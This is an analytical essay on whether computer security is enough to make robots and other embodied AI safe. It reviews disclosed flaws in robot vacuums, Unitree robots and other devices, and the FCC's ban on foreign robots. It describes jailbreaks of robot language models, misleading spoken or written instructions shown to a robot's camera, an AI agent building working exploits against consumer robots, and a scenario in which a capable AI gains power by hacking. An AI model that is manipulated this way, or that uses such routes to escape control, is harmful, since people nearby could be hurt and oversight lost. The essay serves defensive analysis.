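# Is computer security enough to make robots and other embodied AI safe?

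## The claim, and how laptops and phones are protected

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world and acts on it through a machine such as a robot, drone or car. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe such machines already delivering packages, patrolling public spaces as security guards and caring for people in elder-care homes. They say embodied AI combines two older technologies: classical robots, which have bodies but little autonomy, and agentic AI, software that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision but has no body. They concede that the name is partly marketing, meant to set recent products apart from traditional robotics. Other writers call much the same machines "physical AI".

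Robots and other embodied AI systems all contain computers, which engineers have spent decades learning to protect from intruders. Some people therefore treat robot safety as ordinary computer security and assume that a robot is safe if the device is secure. Whether they are right depends on where harmful motion comes from, which requires understanding how a robot turns a request into movement.

### From a command to a movement

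Suppose the owner of a kitchen robot arm, from another room, types a request into a phone app for the arm to take a pan off the heat. The app logs in to the owner's account on the manufacturer's server, which sends the request to the robot over the internet. The robot runs several programs at once, often on more than one computer. Middleware, such as the widely used ROS 2, carries messages between them, so one program can publish camera images and another can read them. Sensors supply those images, the angle of each joint, and perhaps the force on the gripper.

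A learned policy then selects the movement. This is a model trained to turn observations and instructions into actions, replacing hand-written rules. Much of the recent excitement is about vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written or spoken instruction and output robot movements. Perlo and colleagues explain that a VLA model treats control as next-token prediction. Just as a language model computes a likely next word from the words before it, a VLA model computes the next small piece of a movement from a sequence of images and words.

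That output is often a target, such as where the gripper should be a fraction of a second later. A controller, usually a conventional program that uses no machine learning, compares the target with the measured joint angles and adjusts the current to each motor many times a second. Motors, like valves and brakes, are actuators, the parts that turn a signal into motion or force. As the arm moves, the cameras deliver new images and the loop runs again.

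Some machines also have a safety filter, a safety controller, or both. A safety filter is a simple program that changes or blocks unsafe commands from the learned policy before they reach the actuators. A safety controller is a separate computer whose only task is to stop a machine or process before it becomes dangerous.

### Device security, functional safety and alignment

Device security means keeping unauthorised people and code from reading, changing or running anything on a computer. Functional safety is the engineering discipline of keeping a machine from injuring people when its parts fail. Such failures, like a worn brake or a broken wire, can happen without an attacker. Much of the work consists of bringing the machine to a safe state, a condition it can stay in without endangering anyone. Alignment concerns whether an AI system pursues what its designers and users intend, which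 it might fail to do even when nobody has broken into the robot and all its parts work.

These aims can conflict. Engineers use the term operational technology for computers that run physical equipment, from assembly lines to building ventilation. In office systems, the confidentiality and integrity of data matter most, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. In operational technology, human safety comes first and protection of the process second. Requiring a password to use an emergency-stop button, for example, would control access but would be terrible engineering, because it would delay the stop. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. The institute began revising the guide in January with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

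Perlo and colleagues divide the physical harm that embodied AI can do into malicious and accidental, and neither category belongs to a single discipline. Accidental causes include hardware malfunctions, which functional safety addresses, and misspecified goals, which alignment addresses. They imagine a humanoid robot that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table because its model does not infer from the tilt that the glass will end up broken. They count jailbreaks among the malicious causes. In a jailbreak, someone words a request to get around the restrictions that developers trained into a model. Researchers have demonstrated jailbreaks on commercial four-legged robots and driving assistants. A jailbreak can succeed without a break-in, because the person who words the request may be authorized to talk to the machine.

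### Three versions of the claim

Somebody who says that cybersecurity makes robots safe may mean any of the following:

- Device security is necessary for robot safety. A robot that a stranger can take over is not safe, however good its brakes and its training.
- Device security is enough against attackers. Accidents remain, but nobody can turn a well-secured robot into a weapon.
- Device security is enough altogether. Secure the computers and the rest is ordinary product quality.

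Hardly anyone disputes that device security is necessary. The World Economic Forum's April 2026 article *AI is interacting with the real world* argues that it is needed because, when software handles perception, planning and actuation, a compromise at any point in the chain can make a vehicle weighing several tonnes move unpredictably. In one of its scenarios, an attacker inverts a car's control logic so that the car slows when it should accelerate. In another, a tampered robot in a pharmacy warehouse puts the wrong medicine into correctly labelled containers. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but researchers have repeatedly gained remote access to the brakes and steering of real cars.

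The same article mentions altered road signs, which can lead a vehicle's vision system to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign even though no one has touched the vehicle's computers. The definition of security above matches what a security team for laptops and phones mostly does. It is narrower than ordinary usage, which may include resistance to altered signs. A defender of the claim could adopt the broader meaning, but if "security" covers every defence against every harmful input, the claim becomes true by definition and an engineer can't use it to decide which defences to build.

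### The best case, and the lost sandbox

The best case for the claim starts with the point that people introduce every security flaw, through a coding mistake or a false assumption, so people can also remove it. For small programs, engineers can go further and use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code does what a written specification requires. Verified operating-system kernels and sandboxes already exist, and engineers have flown a helicopter on software of this kind. The argument then treats a robot as a computer with motors. Every movement of its arm results from a number that some program wrote, so securing the programs is enough to secure the movements.

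The debate about AI risk includes a broader version of this argument. A very capable AI system with harmful goals would need a way to gain power, and one of the main ways is to break into other computers. If engineers removed nearly all the flaws in important software, and also replaced the old software in embedded devices, they would block much of that route. This is appealing for robots because a hijacked robot would let such a system act in the physical world.

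Security practitioners have several objections, mostly about money and time:

- Secure software has to compete with insecure software that reaches the market sooner and costs less, and buyers can rarely tell the two apart.
- Old devices stay in service and administrators misconfigure new ones. Attackers look for the weakest machine that serves their purpose, so a few verified systems among many careless ones help less than one might hope.
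- A proof covers only what its specification describes. Some attacks exploit physical effects in memory chips, which a proof about the code may leave out entirely.
- Layered defences buy time, and defenders have calibrated that time to human attackers. An AI system that merely worked faster than people would use it up.

Nearly unhackable software may still be possible, and the events of 2026 described below make it look more attainable than before. The claim is weaker in its step from secured programs to secured movements. That step holds for a machine whose every rule somebody wrote down and checked, but nobody can yet write the specification for a learned policy. A proof checker can't work with a statement like "take the pan off the heat without hurting anyone". A verified kernel would run the policy exactly as trained, mistakes included. The argument from AI risk has the same gap. It assumes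 the AI system is an intruder to keep out, but the owner of a robot with a learned policy has deliberately installed the AI system and connected it to the motors.

Another reply concerns the tools that limit the harm from mistakes on ordinary computers. Digital actions take place in an environment that people built and can monitor and control. An administrator who distrusts a program can run it in a sandbox, which keeps it from affecting anything else, or do a dry run, which reports what the program would do without doing it. They can also test it on an exact copy of the real data, hold its actions until a person approves them, and restore the system to an earlier state if something goes wrong. People trust digital systems in large part because of these tools, often without noticing them.

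Robotics has counterparts for most of these tools, but they provide estimates where the digital tools provide guarantees. A simulator takes the place of the sandbox and the dry run, but it never reproduces friction, lighting and human behaviour exactly. A robot's log records what its sensors and software registered, which may differ from what happened in the room. A safety filter relies on an estimate of where a person's hand is, and that estimate may be wrong. Human approval takes seconds, which is too slow when a load is falling. Rollback often has no counterpart, because a command can't undo an injury such as a burn.

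The strength of this reply depends on how good the estimates are. If safety results from a simulator reliably held for the real machine, a dry run would again be possible for practical purposes, and much of the objection would no longer apply. But Perlo and colleagues report that models trained purely in simulation still often fail to act as intended in the real world, a problem known as the reality gap.

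### How a phone keeps intruders out

Confidence in the claim comes from the protection of laptops and phones, which has become very good. Android, Google's operating system for phones, is a convenient example because its engineers have published the reasoning behind its security. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) starts by assuming that thieves will get hold of the phone, an adversary controls the network, and some installed apps are malicious.

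*Taming the Security-Energy Paradox* (2026) describes Verified Boot, which protects a phone from the moment it starts. The process relies on a small piece of trusted hardware, and each stage of the start-up software checks the next stage's digital signature before running it. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. If the signed code has been changed, the check fails, so an intruder's changes to the system software cannot survive a restart.

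Developers also sign their apps, so that nobody else, including the app store, can replace or remove parts of the code unnoticed. Mayrhofer and colleagues acknowledge a known limit of this scheme, which is that the phone accepts the signing key on trust when the app is first installed. A signature shows who published the code but is no evidence of the code's quality.

Android then keeps the apps apart. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) explains that an app's signing certificate helps determine the user identity it runs under, and each app runs in its own process with its own files. System-wide rules also restrict what programs may do to one another, even if they have administrator rights. A traditional laptop, by contrast, gives every program the full authority of the logged-in user. Mayrhofer and colleagues point out that ransomware can therefore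 encrypt all of a user's files without breaking any security rule, because the user's account is allowed to rewrite them. Harm through permitted actions was thus a problem for computer security long before it was a concern for robots.

Apps are isolated from one another, and permissions control what can pass between them. An app has to declare that it needs access to the camera or the location, and the user agrees or declines. Permissions are based on what Mayrhofer and colleagues call multi-party consent, in which an action goes ahead only if the user, the developer and the platform all agree. Otherwise Android blocks the action, which its designers regard as the safe default. When a user shares a photo, for example, the user picks the receiving app, the sending app offers the picture, the receiving app accepts it, and the operating system passes on only that picture. The designers also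 want users to be able to undo a decision wherever possible, since even careful people sometimes press the wrong button.

Encryption protects the data on a stolen phone and the messages sent over a hostile network. On a stolen phone it relies on a locked screen, and people are more likely to use a screen lock when unlocking is convenient. 77 per cent of devices with a fingerprint sensor had a secure lock screen, against 50 per cent of those without one. If an intruder gets past all these defences, a factory reset wipes the part of the memory that apps and users can write to. The phone then depends only on code that Verified Boot has checked, and the owner can restore photographs from a backup.

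Updates fix the flaws that remain. Phones download them automatically, though not always promptly. Android Authority, a news site, reported that some manufacturers promise security updates for their cheaper models only every two or three months, and that in some regions mobile carriers have to approve an update first.

### Fewer flaws, faster patches

The past few years support the optimists. A memory-safety flaw is a mistake that lets a program read or write memory outside the area meant for it. Attackers value these flaws because they can often use them to run their own code. In much of the industry, they have made up around 70 per cent of all vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that their share of Android vulnerabilities fell below 20 per cent for the first time that year. Google had switched to Rust for new code, a programming language that rules out most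 such mistakes before the program runs.

He also reports that Android's older C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines, and its Rust code about 0.2, a reduction of more than a thousandfold. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw, which the team caught before release, in roughly five million lines, and people have had fewer years to find flaws in the Rust code. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but even if it were too high by a factor of ten, the reduction would still be more than a hundredfold.

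In 2026, AI systems that search for software flaws increased the pace of repair. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, reported that Microsoft fixed 1,093 vulnerabilities in its November update and more than 1,400 in October. That brought the year's total to more than 5,100, compared with an average of around 100 a month a year earlier. Microsoft credits AI for much of the increase. Other vendors also released large batches of fixes. Google's Chrome browser received 213 on 3 November, and Abdullahi (2026), in *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*, reported that the month's Android fixes included one for a critical flaw that an attacker could exploit without any action by the phone's owner.

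The security researcher Bruce Schneier regards the surge as a case of AI helping defenders more than attackers. In *Microsoft's Patching*, Schneier (2026) makes the optimists' prediction that the number of newly found flaws will keep rising as the tools improve, then fall as the flaws run out. But he warns that AI systems are also good at working out from a patch which flaw it repairs, so attackers can exploit the flaw on any machine that has not yet installed the patch. He writes that the time available for patching has shrunk to "immediately".

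Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti, quoted by Krebs, says researchers and vendors catalogued about 95,000 vulnerabilities this year, while the US cybersecurity agency added only 217, or about one in 440, to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit. About 44 per cent of the exploited ones were in internet-facing equipment and in tools for remote access and management. This matters for robots because manufacturers and fleet operators often manage them remotely.

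### What this protection takes for granted

All of this works on a phone partly because of facts about phones that nobody needs to state. Four of them matter for robots.

Restarting a phone to install an update is harmless because the phone is unusable for only a minute or two. NIST lists rebooting as an acceptable response in office systems but says it may not be acceptable in operational technology, where owners plan outages days or weeks ahead, test each update with the vendor and sometimes have to revalidate the equipment afterwards. They therefore can't install updates "immediately", to use Schneier's word. The equipment also commonly stays in use for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for an office computer. A kitchen robot is easier to restart than a refinery, but restarting it while it is holding a pan of hot oil could be dangerous, and a drone that restarts in mid-air falls.

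When Android blocks an action the user hasn't consented to, the worst result is usually an annoyed user. Blocking a robot's command can be more dangerous. If a robot arm has lifted a pan and its software rejects the next command because a signature check failed, the pan stays where it is, possibly over somebody's hand. Whether a refusal is safe depends on what the robot is doing at that moment, so the rule "when in doubt, block" needs further work before it can be applied to robots.

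Data can be restored, and Android's designers write that a factory reset returns a phone to a "safe state". They mean that the phone once again runs only software whose integrity it can verify. In functional safety, a "safe state" is one in which the machine endangers nobody. A robot arm that has just been reset can meet the first definition but not the second if its gripper is still holding a pan above a child's head.

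Laptops and phones can check the origin of some inputs. A signature ties an app to its developer, and encryption can tie a message to its sender. Light that reaches a camera carries no signature, and neither does speech. Phones take in unsigned material all the time, and the Android designers plan for it. They worry that a malformed video might exploit a bug in the program that plays it, but they have little reason to worry that the video is false, because the phone only displays it. A robot uses camera images to decide how to move, so a false image can make it move wrongly.

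### The test

The test for whether phone-style protection would stop a harm is whether a perfectly secured device would have prevented it.

"Perfectly secured" here means that no unauthorised person or code can read, change or run anything on the robot's computers, the owner's phone and account, or the manufacturer's servers. No real product comes close, but assuming perfect security grants optimists everything they hope for and avoids an argument about how good security can get. If perfect security would have prevented the harm in a given case, that case is evidence that device security is necessary. If it would not have prevented the harm and somebody attacked the robot, security is not enough against attackers. If it would not have prevented the harm and nobody attacked the robot, security is not enough even without attackers.

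In the kitchen example, the arm might swing the hot pan at a person standing beside the stove. At least five different sequences of events could lead to that movement.

- A stolen account. Somebody obtains the owner's password, logs in and commands the swing. Perfect security prevents this, because the thief is an unauthorised person. The verdict is generous, since in practice people hand their passwords to convincing strangers.
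- A forged internal message. Malicious code inside the robot sends the controller a movement command that appears to come from the learned policy. Perfect security prevents this as well: the code could not have run, and the controller would have rejected a message without a valid origin.
- A deceived sensor. Somebody feeds the depth camera a false physical signal, a technique known as sensor spoofing, and the measured position of the stove shifts by half a metre. The arm follows a path that would have been clear if the measurement had been right. Every program is authentic and every message is genuine, so perfect security changes nothing.
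- A misleading instruction. A guest says something to the robot, or leaves a note in view of the camera, and the VLA model converts the words into a dangerous movement. Perlo and colleagues warn of this route, in which a scene or a text yields physical instructions that defences built for images alone or language alone do not anticipate. The owner could restrict who may give spoken commands, but a camera in a kitchen has to take in whatever is in the kitchen.
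- The policy's own mistake. Nobody interferes at all. In the training data no one ever stood on that side of the stove, and the model outputs a wide swing because wide swings had always worked. Perfect security delivers that output to the motors intact.

Perfect device security would prevent only the stolen account and the forged message. An attacker could still deceive a sensor or give a misleading instruction, which counts against the view that security is enough to stop attackers. The policy could also make a mistake without any attacker, which counts against the broader view that security is enough to make the system safe. Because the example is invented, we can't use it to judge how often each of these happens. If nearly all real harm came through stolen accounts, the claim that security is enough would still be good practical advice, even though it would be wrong in principle.

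In all five histories, the motors receive the same currents and the pan follows the same arc. A fixed cap on joint speed, built into hardware that the policy cannot override, would therefore help in each one, though a hot pan can burn someone even when it moves slowly. The World Economic Forum article emphasizes cyberattacks, but it also recommends such limits, which are part of functional safety.

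## Getting in: accounts, wireless links and updates

The owner's request to take the pan off the heat passes through a phone app, an account on the manufacturer's server and a wireless link before it reaches the robot's motors. Software updates take much the same route. An outsider who takes over any part of this route can send the robot their own requests. Since 2025, security researchers have done this with vacuum cleaners, a lawnmower, robot dogs and humanoids. Because these cases come from researchers who reported what they found, they are good evidence of what an attacker could do, but only weak evidence of how often anyone tries.

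### One credential, thousands of machines

In February 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI robot vacuum with a game controller. According to Fortune (2026), he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the security token that proved he owned the vacuum. But the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched through their cameras, listened through their microphones and compiled floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the flaw instead, and DJI fixed it within weeks.

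Shark vacuums had a similar flaw on a larger scale. Each vacuum holds a digital certificate that identifies it to Amazon's cloud, which carries messages between the vacuum and the services of its manufacturer, SharkNinja. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* explains that SharkNinja had never restricted each certificate to its own vacuum. An attacker who copied one vacuum's certificate could therefore command others in the same cloud region and access their camera feeds, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords. The researcher, who publishes as tokay0, tested this only on vacuums he had bought. He also monitored one region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers; 673,816 of those vacuums responded to a harmless probe. He didn't take them over, but the number gives some idea of how many an attacker might have reached.

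Edwin Shuttleworth of the security firm Finite State called the flaw "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" (quoted in Rogerson, 2026, *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*). Authentication checks who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. The equivalent on a laptop would be a bank's website that checks a customer's password correctly and then displays any account whose number the customer types in. Web developers have known about this mistake for decades. The fix is for the server to check that each credential gives access only to its own device. SharkNinja made that change on 20 July, more than four months after tokay0's report, and owners didn't have to install anything.

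### Joining the Wi-Fi

Many robots have no screen or keyboard for entering a Wi-Fi password, so the owner's phone sends it over Bluetooth, at a point when the robot can't yet identify its owner. Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots, has had serious flaws in this step two years in a row.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published details of a security flaw in Unitree robots in September 2025. *CVE-2025-35027*, its entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), classes it as command injection, meaning that the robot runs text it should only store. The flaw affected two four-legged models and two humanoids because they share firmware, the software built into a device. Red Hot Cyber's *Critical flaws in Chinese robots* (2025) reported that an attacker within Bluetooth range could gain complete control of a robot and that the infection could then spread to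 other Unitree robots by itself.

The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, and IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the company stopped answering in July. Unitree publicly acknowledged security problems on 29 September. MITRE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the formal record of the flaw, lists G1 humanoid firmware up to version 1.4.4 as affected and later versions as unaffected, which suggests that an update fixed the flaw.

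In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more flaws, this time in the G1 EDU. Each gave an outsider full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), attackers could exploit one from a nearby network and the other from within Bluetooth range. The Bluetooth attack depended on two familiar kinds of mistake. Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's secret key to anyone with a valid account, without checking that they owned the robot. The robot's setup software also had a memory-safety flaw, a type of bug that Rust mostly prevents.

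In July, before Laflamme published, Unitree added the missing ownership check, which stopped the attack as he had demonstrated it. The check doesn't stop anyone who had already obtained a robot's key, so the robots also needed new firmware. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) says Unitree released an update on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it. He received $6,700 in rewards and praised the company's quick response, a marked improvement on its silence in 2025.

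Laflamme also says that one hacked G1 could infect the next. His test with two robots in one room showed that one robot can infect another, but not how far an infection would spread. Worms have spread between laptops for decades, usually over the internet, where distance doesn't matter. A worm that depends on Bluetooth needs vulnerable robots within tens of metres of each other. Few homes have two humanoids, but a warehouse or a university laboratory might have a roomful, and an infection there could put several heavy machines under one attacker's control.

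### Ten flaws in a robot dog

Each of these disclosures concerns one weak point. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, examined a whole product, Unitree's Go2, to find out how many weak points a single robot has. The Go2 is a mid-priced robot dog that can converse using a language model. The researchers eavesdropped on its Bluetooth traffic, intercepted its internet connections, took its phone app apart, tested its cloud service and probed its hardware ports.

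They found ten flaws, which they call the "Ten Sins". Five were in the sensors and control modules, which include the wireless links, and four in the core components, which include the phone app and the cloud service. The last was in a port for extensions. Only one of the ten concerned the behaviour of the AI model, which applied its safety rules inconsistently from one language to another. The other nine have close counterparts on phones and laptops, where engineers dealt with them long ago:

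| Flaw in the Go2 | Usual protection on a phone or laptop |
|---|---|
| The same built-in encryption key in every robot | A separate key for each device |
| Predictable tokens when a phone connects | Fresh random values for each connection |
| Wi-Fi password leaks during setup | Encrypted setup messages |
| No check that a server's certificate is genuine | The browser or operating system checks it |
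| One fixed password for remote login | Remote login off by default |
| Phone app relays commands from any other app | Apps run in isolation, with permissions between them |
| Weak proof of ownership when an account claims or releases a robot (two flaws) | An activation lock tied to the owner's account |
| Firmware open to copying and alteration through a port | Verified Boot and encrypted storage |

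Huang and colleagues conclude that the dominant risks come from the infrastructure around the model. Their strongest reason is that a forged movement command bypasses the model, so even careful training to refuse dangerous requests can't stop it.

The nine-to-one ratio is weaker support because most of the team's methods were suited to finding flaws in radio links, apps and servers. A team that specialised in jailbreaks could probably have filled a list of ten with faults in the model. The ten flaws are also not equally dangerous. The study does show that the Go2 lacked protections that phone buyers take for granted, and that anyone worried only about which commands the robot's AI might accept would have missed these gaps. The researchers recommend basic protections, such as a separate key for each robot and signed firmware, and separating the part that handles conversation from the part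 that controls movement.

### An AI agent searches three household robots

Robot makers have been informally protected because few people understood robots well enough to attack them. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cybersecurity AI* that AI has removed this protection. They gave an AI agent called CAI the names of three consumer products: a robotic lawnmower, a window-cleaning robot, and a powered exoskeleton that helps its wearer walk. Without technical documentation, the agent looked for each robot's wireless and network connections, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, built a working attack to confirm what it found. A human operator guided the process and intervened for safety when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud.

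The agent helped find 38 flaws: 9 in the lawnmower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), an account by one of the study's co-authors, counts 16 of them as critical and 14 as high in severity. The researchers assigned these ratings themselves. Several of the flaws could have hurt someone:

- Every lawnmower of the model carried the same built-in credentials. With one machine's credentials and a poorly protected server, the team could list 267 connected lawnmowers and send commands to any of them.
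- The exoskeleton accepted Bluetooth connections from any device in range, and the commands available to that device included motor control. The team suspected that a further flaw could reverse a motor's direction but did not confirm it.
- The window cleaner obeyed movement commands from strangers up to about 70 metres away, going by the data sheet of its Bluetooth module. An attacker might switch off the suction that holds it to the glass.

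The evidence for AI's role in finding the flaws is weaker than the evidence for the flaws themselves. The paper's abstract says the search would previously have taken months of specialised research, but the paper's own comparison estimates that experts would need 33 hours for work the agent did in about 7, which makes the agent about five times faster. An independent human team reached similar results on the exoskeleton in roughly 5 hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that the times are approximate and not controlled measurements. Two of the 38 flaws are based only on reading code, without a working attack, and the team saw another only once.

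The paper also says that anyone with such tools can now attack a robot, but the study did not compare novices with experts, so it can't establish this. Azdoufal's vacuum is better evidence, since he used an ordinary coding assistant and wasn't trying to break in. Most of the paper's authors also have a commercial interest, since they work for Alias Robotics, which developed the agent and a defensive product for robots. The paper ends by calling for defences based on AI.

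The flaws seem indisputably elementary. In 2017, IOActive examined more than a dozen robots and found nearly 50 flaws, including network services without a login, unencrypted messages and unsigned updates. Nine years later, the three new products had the same kinds of flaw. That is a discouraging sign about the industry, but it also means that defenders mostly need to apply what they already know.

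### Counting the known flaws

Case studies can't tell us how typical these products are. A database that the Robotic Hacking Community launched on 2 December 2026 goes some way towards an answer. The group is linked to DEF CON, the annual hacker conference, and the database collects publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November:

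- Attackers can exploit 897 of 1,134 assessed flaws (79.1 per cent) over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only 8 require touching the hardware.
- Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, 167 (65.5 per cent) are open to attack over a network with no login and no action by the user.
- The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of those 255 (49.8 per cent). For AI software the share was 90 per cent.
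- It judged that 81 of the 255 (31.8 per cent) could have serious effects on physical safety. This is its own assessment and does not reflect actual attacks.

The group that collected these numbers has ties to a company that sells robot security and so benefits when robots look insecure. According to the group's entry on CTFtime, a website for hacking competitions, the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 organise the group's Robotic Hacking Village. VicOne is a Tokyo company that, according to The Robot Report, helps robot makers and operators find cyber risks and protect their machines. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community "vendor-neutral". The commercial interest is a reason for caution about the figure for physical safety, because the group had to use its judgement there. It matters less for the figure on whether an attack requires a login.

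The selection of flaws is a bigger problem. The database includes only flaws that somebody looked for and disclosed, and researchers tend to look at robots they can afford and connections they can test from a desk. The proportions describe known flaws, and the chance that a given robot is vulnerable could be quite different. Some flaws without a confirmed fix may also have been fixed. Manufacturers can fix a cloud service without announcing it, whereas developers of open-source AI software publish their fixes, so part of the gap between 50 and 90 per cent may come from record-keeping. I still expect much of the gap to be real, given how manufacturers have responded to researchers.

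### Known remedies that arrive late

Perfect device security would have prevented almost every attack described so far. The exception is the Go2's inconsistent behaviour across languages, which someone allowed to talk to the robot could exploit. Engineers have known how to prevent the other attacks for years, and billions of phones use those protections. The optimists are largely right about this stage of the command's journey, and robot makers could remove a great deal of danger by copying the phone industry.

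Manufacturers don't always fix the flaws that researchers report. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported their findings to Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, the company replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". In 2017 four of six manufacturers responded to IOActive, and two of them promised fixes that they never made. Phone makers have whole departments for this work, but a small company that sells window-cleaning robots may have nobody to write a patch once the product has shipped.

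Patches also have to be delivered securely. The window-cleaning robot accepted new firmware without checking a signature, so attackers could use the update channel to get in. A signature check is easy to add at the design stage but much harder to add to robots already in people's homes, because the update that adds it has to travel over the unprotected channel.

NIST puts the service life of industrial equipment at 10 to 15 years, several times as long as many manufacturers support a phone. A household robot may not last as long as a factory machine, but its motors can easily keep working after its maker stops updating the software. Its owner then has little reason to throw it away, even though it has motors and a radio and no longer gets security fixes.

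Robot owners can do less about these weaknesses than laptop owners can. Shark vacuum owners could not have repaired the permissions on SharkNinja's cloud account. Modern Robotics & A.I. sensibly advises households to keep smart devices on a separate Wi-Fi network, but the lawnmower in the AI-agent study had its own mobile data connection, which bypasses the home network. Laptop owners can also install a different operating system or another company's security software, but few robots allow either.

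A break-in at the cloud service behind a fleet of robots has the largest consequences. In Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot*, Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET says attackers gain more from stolen credentials, management consoles and update channels than from any single machine. The tools that let an operator update thousands of robots together give an intruder the same reach. Phones also depend on central services, but an intruder who controls a fleet of robot lawnmowers can start thousands of blades at once.

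Centralisation also speeds up repair, as when SharkNinja closed its flaw for every customer in one step. Robot makers should try to keep that benefit while limiting what the server can do by itself. If only the developer of an Android app holds the key that signs it, for example, the app store can't alter the code unnoticed. A robot maker could likewise keep its signing key away from the update server. It could also have the owner's phone sign each command, so that the server could pass commands on but not forge them. Signing commands this way would be harder for robots that take their instructions from a planning program in the cloud, because those commands originate on the server.

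### The American ban on new foreign robots

The US government has instead restricted where robots can come from. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the United States, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. It acted on a determination by security agencies convened by the White House. In the FCC's notice of the decision, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), the agencies warn that hostile actors could use such robots to spy on Americans or could "remotely commandeer the robots".

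AP's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) puts China's share of the humanoid market at roughly 85 per cent, but the rule applies to robots produced in any foreign country, whatever the company's nationality. An analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), explains that the rule covers mobile robots above 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) that have sensors, a network connection and software for navigation or remote control. This includes many robot vacuums and lawnmowers but excludes fixed industrial arms and surgical robots. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the rule affects only new models, so shops may keep selling models that are already authorised and people may keep the robots they own.

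The agencies based their determination partly on three incidents. K&L Gates describes an early-2026 flaw that exposed thousands of household robots, the Unitree flaw of September 2025, and an apparent backdoor in Unitree's four-legged Go1 robot that came to light in April 2025. The Go1 shipped with a remote-access service that its owners didn't know about. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), Makris, one of the researchers who found it, could not say whether Unitree had intended surveillance or whether this was "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming".

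The rule uses a robot's place of production as a guide to its risk, but that is a poor guide to whether its security is careless. A robot built in Ohio would not be on the list even if the whole fleet shared one password. SharkNinja is a Massachusetts company, and its flaw was in cloud permissions, which don't depend on where a factory is. Spain's national cybersecurity agency has published flaws, with no reported fix, in a robot dog that the American company Ghost Robotics makes for armed forces and security teams. Foreign manufacturers can apply for an exemption, but K&L Gates reads the process as being more about commitments to move production to the United States than about a technical security audit.

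The assumption is more reasonable if the worry is a manufacturer that means harm, or one whose government can compel it. Device security keeps out unauthorised people, but the manufacturer is authorised, so a malicious update with its genuine signature would pass every check that a phone or robot performs. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reported that a Unitree G1, with no intruder involved, continuously sent audio, video, spatial and motor data to outside servers without its owner's explicit consent. This doesn't show that anyone in China misused the data, but a buyer can't rule out misuse by securing the robot more tightly. The location of the company and its servers does matter here. The same is true of phones, whose owners also have to trust whoever signs the updates.

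The listing would have blocked security updates for robots already in use, because the FCC's rules bar manufacturers from modifying equipment on the Covered List and count such updates as modifications. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) therefore allows software updates for previously authorised robots until at least 1 January 2029. Consumer Reports warns that owners might stop receiving updates after that date, though the government has extended a similar deadline for routers. A robot vacuum bought this year could easily still be running in 2029. If the waiver lapsed, its maker would be barred from fixing the kind of flaw that the agencies cited as their reason for the ban.

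## Messages inside the machine: vehicle networks and robot middleware

A request sent to a robot passes between several programs, and often several computers, before a motor turns. Cars work in much the same way. The cruise control, for example, sends messages to the computer that runs the engine. An intruder who controls one of these computers can usually send messages to the others, and the harm depends largely on whether the others can verify where a message came from.

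On an Android phone, the operating system carries messages between apps and attaches the sender's identity to each one, so a malicious game can't pose as the banking app. The engineers who designed the networks inside cars and robots left this protection out because they assumed every computer on the network was trustworthy.

### The CAN bus

By 2017 a typical new car had between 30 and 100 control units, according to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). These are computers, some very small, that run the brakes, engine, door locks and radio. Most communicate over a CAN (controller area network) bus, a design that Bosch introduced in 1986 to replace bundles of separate wires.

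All the units on a CAN bus share one pair of wires. Each message starts with a number that indicates its contents, such as the speed of a wheel, and its urgency. If two units start sending at the same time, the message with the lower number goes first and the other unit tries again. Every unit receives every message and picks out the ones it needs.

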